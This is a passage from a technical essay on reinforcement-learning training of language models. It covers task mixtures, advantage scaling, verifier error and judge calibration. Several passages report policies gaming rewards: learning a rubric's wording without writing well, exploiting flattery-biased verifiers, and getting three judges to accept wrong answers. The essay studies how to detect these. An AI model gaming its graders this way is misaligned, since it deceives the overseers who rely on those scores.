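A system can also set the share after removing the unanimous groups. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) sets how many surviving groups each task should contribute and keeps sampling until each task has enough or the sampling budget runs out. To save time, it samples tasks with a higher expected discard rate, d, more often, by a factor of up to 1 / (1 − d). At a discard rate of 42%, the full factor is 1.72, which raises a planned share of 30% to the 42% derived above.

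Ramesh and colleagues trained models on several kinds of reasoning problem and, in a nine-task test, improved accuracy on the weakest task by 6 percentage points over *DAPO*. Their method also gave more weight to weak tasks during training, so the sampling accounts for only part of the gain. Every task had checkable answers, and they leave open whether the method extends to other tasks.

Sampling more often restores the number of surviving groups but not the variety of problems. In Gnani's case, almost all the surviving groups would still have come from the same 60% of the problems, and the system would have generated even more answers that it then discarded. Filtering first and then correcting the remaining imbalance would take less compute.

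### From surviving groups to gradients

Even an exact count of surviving groups doesn't show how strongly each kind of prompt changes the policy, because the gradients determine the direction and size of each update. Gnani describes its mixture as roughly 80:20 "at the gradient", but that figure comes from counting groups, not measuring gradients.

One reason the two shares differ is the scale of the rewards. Suppose a program accepts half of the answers to a math problem, while a judge gives half of the answers to an open-ended prompt 0.8 and the other half 0.7. If the system only subtracts the group's average, the advantages are ±0.5 for math and ±0.05 for the open-ended prompt, so the math group counts ten times as much per answer. If it also divides by the standard deviation, both groups get advantages of ±1. But the division also magnifies differences that are only noise, as with the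 nearly equal scores in the HERO example.

A floor on the standard deviation is a compromise between the two. Gnani used one in the run that produced the judge run's starting model, with a minimum divisor of 0.05:

A = (r − mean) / max(std, 0.05)

If half of the answers score 0.51 and half 0.49, the standard deviation is 0.01, and a floor of 0.05 reduces the advantages from ±1 to ±0.2. In a right-or-wrong group of 16 with a single correct answer, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the floor has no effect. The floor therefore shrinks advantages in judge-scored groups with tiny score differences but not in known-answer groups. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the advantages remain zero. The floor also doesn't help when a judge strongly prefers one of two equally good answers.

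Answer length can shift the balance in the other direction when the loss is averaged over all the tokens in the batch, because longer answers then have more weight. If 20 groups in 100 are math and their answers are six times as long as the others, math supplies 60% of the tokens. The original GRPO avoids this by averaging over the tokens of each answer first, so a long answer has no more weight than a short one. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a run that mixes rule-checked prompts with chat requests scored by a language model and averages over all the tokens in the batch. That run also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the scale of its rewards affects the balance too.

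These factors don't explain all of the difference. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled four tasks equally often and measured the gradient from each. The squared gradient norm was up to 15 times as large for programming as for math and, among three sets of math problems, up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for the others. Differences in advantages, rewards or answer lengths did not explain these gaps. Tasks with larger gradients did not reliably improve more, and giving them even more prompts brought no consistent benefit.

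A developer therefore needs to log more than the planned mixture. For each kind of prompt, the log should include how many groups the system generated, how many it kept and how large their gradients were. It should also count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, because they need different fixes. Problems the policy always solves need harder replacements. Problems it always misses may need easier replacements, or their stored answers may be wrong.

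## Which verifier errors known-answer problems can and cannot correct

The main objection to mixing in known-answer problems is that they can expose a verifier's mistakes only on answers that a program can check, even when a run keeps its full planned share of them. In math and code, a program can reward the policy directly, so a bad verifier need not do much harm. On essays and advice, the verifier supplies the whole reward, and there is no stored answer to check its grades against. Known-answer problems therefore protect open-ended training only if correcting the verifier's grades in math also changes how it grades everything else.

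### Shared and task-specific errors

Whether training on known-answer problems also corrects a verifier on other tasks depends on the error. Suppose a verifier has become too lenient with both math solutions and cover letters. A program labels the math solutions, and training penalizes the verifier for approving wrong ones. If the same habit makes it too lenient on both tasks, it will also become stricter with the letters.

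If the verifier has come to prefer letters that flatter the reader, the math labels won't correct this preference, because math solutions contain almost no flattery. Math results can look fine while such an error harms performance on other tasks, as Gnani's losses in translation showed.

Known-answer problems can partly correct a verifier's preference for long answers. Math solutions vary in length, so the verifier can learn from their labels that a longer solution is not more likely to be correct. But it can't learn from them how long a cover letter should be, and if the correct solutions happen to be short, it may even learn to prefer letters that are too brief.

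A small model, invented for illustration and not taken from any published work, makes the difference concrete. Let b be the error that both kinds of task share, and c the error that occurs only on open-ended tasks. Each is the amount by which the verifier's average score exceeds what the answers deserve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Known-answer problems make up a share w of the prompts, and the verifier's own grades reward the rest. At each step:

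change in b = a(1 − w) − k·w·b

change in c = a(1 − w)

Here a is the error that self-rewarding would add per step if every prompt were open-ended, and k is the strength of the correction from known answers. The correction grows with b because a more lenient verifier makes more mistakes for the labels to correct. The shared error stops growing when the two terms in the first line are equal:

b = a(1 − w) / (k·w)

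Nothing in the model reduces c. With a = 0.01 and k = 0.5, and both errors starting at zero, they develop as follows:

| Steps | Shared error, w = 0.1 | Shared error, w = 0.3 | Open-ended error, w = 0.1 | Open-ended error, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Long run | 0.18 | 0.05 | no limit | no limit |

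Tripling the share of known-answer problems lowers the final shared error by about three-quarters. It slows the growth of the open-ended error by only 22%, and only because the run contains fewer open-ended prompts. (Real scores have a maximum, so in practice the growth would end when the verifier gave top marks to every answer of the kind it favors.)

The formula uses the effective share of known-answer problems, so if a planned 30% shrinks to 20%, the shared error settles at 0.08 instead of 0.05. If the known answers reward a separate policy but never train the verifier, k is zero and both errors keep growing. No one has measured a or k in a real run, so the mathematical model shows only the form of the problem.

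### Different standards for different prompts

The model treats leniency as one quantity, but a verifier that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt may grade them by different standards. Math prompts are easy to recognize. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, for example, they all include an instruction to put the final answer in a box. A verifier could learn to be strict when that instruction appears and lenient otherwise. Leniency would then no longer be an error shared by both kinds of prompt, and the labels would correct it only on math. The judge–truth gap on known-answer problems would stay small and would not reveal the leniency that remained on other prompts.

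Judges can differ in accuracy from one subject to another. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small language models as judges on eight benchmarks. The best judged 92% to 97% of math answers correctly but only 76% to 80% of answers on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Judges from the Qwen 2.5 family scored above 90% in math but below 65% in general reasoning. All these questions have known answers, so the gap between math and essays could be even larger. The results don't cover how judges change under training, but they show that a developer can't use a judge's accuracy in math to estimate its accuracy in other subjects.

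### Judges trained on checkable tasks

A better test of the objection is to train a judge on checkable tasks and then measure how well it judges open-ended ones. Neither Moonshot's Kimi K2 paper nor SPELL includes this test.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, did. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to compare two answers after first answering the question itself. It earned 0.5 for a good answer of its own and another 0.5 for choosing the better of the two. They tested it on two sets of pairs from a benchmark called PPE. In one set, a program or a stored answer determines which answer is correct. The other set records which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each row below adds a kind of training data to the row above:

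| Training data | Choosing the correct answer | Choosing the answer people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Math pairs | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| + questions from other subjects with known answers | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| + human preferences | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Training on math alone made the judge better at recognizing correct answers and worse at predicting human preferences. Using known answers from more subjects undid most of the loss, but only training on human preferences made the judge better at predicting them than it was at the start. This didn't make it any worse at recognizing correct answers.

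The loss of 5.7 points is uncertain. Sun and colleagues used at most 512 pairs from each part of a benchmark, so a score near 60% may have a standard error of about 2 points. The amount of training data may also have grown from row to row, which could explain some of the recovery. Even so, there is no sign that math labels improved the judging of open-ended answers.

Before training, the judge picked the wrong answer on 37.3% of the questions it could solve itself. Training on math pairs alone cut this to 20.9%, and the other data did not lower it further. The judge had learned to use its own solution when grading, which helps only when the question has a solution to compare against.

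Rewarding the judge only for its own answers made it worse at judging. Both scores fell below their starting points, to 53.4% and 52.5%, even with all the training data. This agrees with *URPO*, in which the model trained without ranked answers remained a weak judge.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges on a mixture of 5,000 math pairs and 17,000 pairs from real chats. To get a worse answer to a chat request, they had a model alter the request and answer the altered version. The order of every pair was therefore known without human labels. The judges improved on the same two kinds of test:

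| Judge | Correct answer, before and after | Preferred answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 54.7% → 59.2% | 56.4% → 60.3% |
| 70 billion parameters | 65.7% → 72.9% | 65.9% → 66.3% |

The smaller judge improved about equally at recognizing correct answers and predicting preferences. The larger one gained 7.2 points in recognizing correct answers but only 0.4 in predicting preferences, which is within the margin of error. This was despite more than three-quarters of its training pairs coming from chats. One explanation is that the larger model could already tell when an answer missed the point of a request and had little else to learn from the altered requests. Predicting which of two good answers people will prefer depends on finer differences.

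The larger judge improved much more on RewardBench, from 77.4% to 90.1% on difficult chat pairs and from 77.6% to 91.9% on safety. But Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to select the version they reported, so those gains may be somewhat inflated. J1 always combined math labels with chat pairs, so its results can't show whether math labels alone improve judgment on other tasks.

Transfer looks better when the uncheckable task resembles the checkable one. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TIR-Judge, which can run Python code while it grades. Most of its training data for instruction following had requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 58.4% to 80.8% on pairs with such requirements. On IFBench, which includes many requirements that no program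 can check, it improved from 61.3% to 68.9%, about a third as much. Some of that gain may come from the checkable requirements in IFBench or from the human preferences in the training data. Still, the result makes sense because a judge that has learned to check requirements one by one can do the same with a requirement about tone.

### What rule-based rewards teach the policy

Known answers could also help open-ended tasks without improving the verifier, if a policy that learns to solve math problems also learns to write better essays. To test this, Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the rewards separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run, with the same algorithm and number of steps. The prompts were competition math, questions from many subjects with reference answers, chat requests, or a mixture. The reward came either from a check against the reference answer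 or from a frozen reward model without access to one.

The table shows win rates on two open-ended tests, with the AlpacaEval rates corrected for length, and accuracy in math:

| Prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| Math | Rule-based check | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Many subjects | Model comparing with the reference | 35.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
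| Math | Reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Half math, half chat | Check for math, reward model for chat | 46.5 | 76.3 | 81.0 |
| Half math, half chat | Reward model | 54.0 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

Scores on both open-ended tests rose with the share of chat prompts (none, half, all) when the reward model graded everything, but stayed low for every prompt mix when responses were checked against reference answers. More known-answer problems did not help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 and 65.0, about the same as the policy trained on math alone.

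Training on math with a rule-based check achieved 45% of the largest gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of the largest gain on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues' conclusion that gains in open-ended quality require a reward model is therefore true only of the best results. The starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so some of the gain from math may be a one-time benefit that a model already trained to follow them would not get.

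The chat policy still scored higher than the math policy, 77.0 to 62.8, when Arena-Hard corrected for length and formatting, so longer answers do not fully explain the advantage of chat training. A second judge from another company, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but ranked the policies in the same order.

In the mixed runs, using the rule-based check instead of the reward model on the math half raised MATH-500 by 2.4 points and lowered AlpacaEval by 7.5. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 when they combined them with the check, and this change in scale may account for part of the effect. The reward model stayed frozen in every run, so the study can't show whether known answers keep a changing verifier accurate. It does show that known answers can't replace the verifier, so errors in its grading of chat answers still matter.

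### How much error training can tolerate

One reply to the objection is that a verifier doesn't need to be very accurate. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question has a rubric, which lists criteria with positive or negative weights. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the sum of their weights divided by the sum of all the rubric's positive weights.

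Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria. Advising emergency care adds 10 points, asking how long the pain has lasted adds 5, and recommending a drug dose subtracts 5. An answer that advises emergency care and recommends a dose earns (10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33. If the verifier fails to detect the dose, the reward doubles to 0.67.

Plesner and colleagues compared up to 12 verifiers in each setting and used three stronger models to score the trained policies. The verifier that agreed best with the stronger models often did not produce the best policy. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37 on medical questions, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok. The policy trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45. Averaged over all subjects, Gemma's policies came within 0.01 of the best result, and grading with Gemma cost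 about 99% less than grading with the stronger models.

Training with a weak verifier, LFM2 24B, left the smallest policy well below its starting level. Qwen3-8B also ended below its starting level when it learned from grades given by Qwen3-8B itself, a failure more relevant to co-training. Yet as a verifier, Qwen3-8B agreed with the stronger models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on the hard medical questions, with an F1 of 0.76 for both. (F1 combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of satisfied criteria that the verifier approves.) Plesner and colleagues did not determine why the self-graded run failed. The policy and the verifier may have had the same blind spots, in which case an equally accurate verifier from another family would be safer.

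These results only partly answer the objection. The verifiers were existing models that did not train during the run, so their errors could not drift. The rubrics also specified what a good answer contains, which left less room for a bias toward flattery. If the stronger models shared that bias with the verifiers, the scores would have counted flattery as quality. The bias would also be a consistent error, the kind Wilson and colleagues found more damaging than random mistakes.

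### Keeping a judge's confidence accurate

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, try to make a judge's scores mean what they appear to mean. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a 0.8 are in fact correct. Their judge, which has about 26 billion parameters, reads a math problem and a solution without the stored answer and returns a probability p that the final answer is correct. They then adjust it:

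reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

As before, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants a and b were fitted to 1,024 labeled solutions written by other models, and both constants and the judge stayed fixed during training. Known answers therefore set the scale of the reward but did not otherwise train the judge.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH-500 with rewards from the calibrated judge, about as much as with stored answers (76.9%). Random rewards added less than a point. On 25,600 of the policy's own solutions, the judge's stated confidence differed from the share of correct solutions by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary judge built on the same model and calibrated on the same labels. The calibrated judge showed no sign of becoming less accurate as the policy changed, though training lasted only 100 steps.

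The judge's calibration was worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that it mostly failed. The judge gave the policy's solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with stored answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

Calibration also can't remove a judge's bad preference, because the formula never changes which of two answers scores higher as long as a is positive. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 become 0.86 and 0.43. If the first answer scored higher because it flatters the reader, it still scores higher after calibration. Calibration reduces the damage from an overconfident judge, but correcting the judge's ranking requires new information about the answers. The experiment trained and tested the policy only on math, so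 it is unclear whether constants fitted to math would suit essays.

### Labels for open-ended answers

For tasks without known answers, the most direct complement is fresh human preferences between answers from the current policy. Sun and colleagues got their best judge by adding human preferences to known answers. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging creative writing, supports using labels from the task itself. Reward models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained on its data, beat the best general-purpose judge in its comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before deciding made it worse at this task, so written reasoning may hurt in judging fiction even though it helps in math.

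Human labels are expensive, but checking for drift takes fewer of them than training does. If agreement with people falls from 70% to 60%, labeling about 350 comparisons before the fall and 350 after it gives an 80% chance of detecting the change, by a standard calculation.

Developers can also construct pairs of open-ended answers for which they know in advance which answer is better. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, had a language model answer the same question with and without access to a source document, and labeled the answer written with the document as better. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 27,000 such pairs, with tools to look up evidence, chose correctly in 91% of new pairs made the same way. It was right 78% and 79% of the time on two general tests of judging. A judge can learn from these labels to prefer well-supported answers, but the labels contain no information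 about tone or flattery.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses constructed pairs in co-training itself. One model writes difficult tasks, a second answers them, and a separate judge supplies the rewards. The judge learns from two kinds of response pair. In the first, it should prefer the answering model's response over one from the task writer, which is never trained to answer tasks. In the second, it should prefer a response assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks over one written in a single attempt. The labels for both kinds of pair are independent of the judge's own scores.

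Updating the judge helped most on open-ended tests, where no program could check the answers. After ten rounds, the average on these tests was 20.8 with an updated judge and 16.4 with a frozen one. On checkable tests, the averages were 54.4 and 52.7. The two runs stayed close for three rounds, and then the run with the frozen judge stopped improving.

The labels were far from perfect. Chu and colleagues checked them by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two responses in each pair. For the pairs with the task writer, its agreement with the labels fell from 88% to about 66% over the run. For the subtask pairs, agreement was only 21% in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong, but it later rose to between 70% and 80%. The judge started as a reward model that others had already trained on preference data, so the method extends what the judge had already learned about preferences.

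Rubrics are another complement, but Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that a policy can learn to satisfy the wording of a fixed rubric without writing well. They change the criteria during training and have the judge compare answers instead of scoring them individually. In creative writing, people preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This shows that the method as a whole works, but not how much the changing criteria contribute.

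A frozen second judge costs little to run. Plesner and colleagues estimate that Gemma 4 26B grades 1,000 medical tasks for 45 cents. A frozen judge can't drift, so if the verifier's scores rise on new answers while the second judge's don't, either the verifier has changed or the policy has found a weakness that only the verifier has. Regrading a fixed set of old essays shows whether the verifier has changed, because nothing else can alter those scores. A second judge from a different model family is less likely to share the verifier's weaknesses, but this isn't guaranteed, since Zhou's policy learned to get three judges to accept more wrong answers at once. A second judge is therefore more useful for choosing which answers people should check than for replacing human checks.
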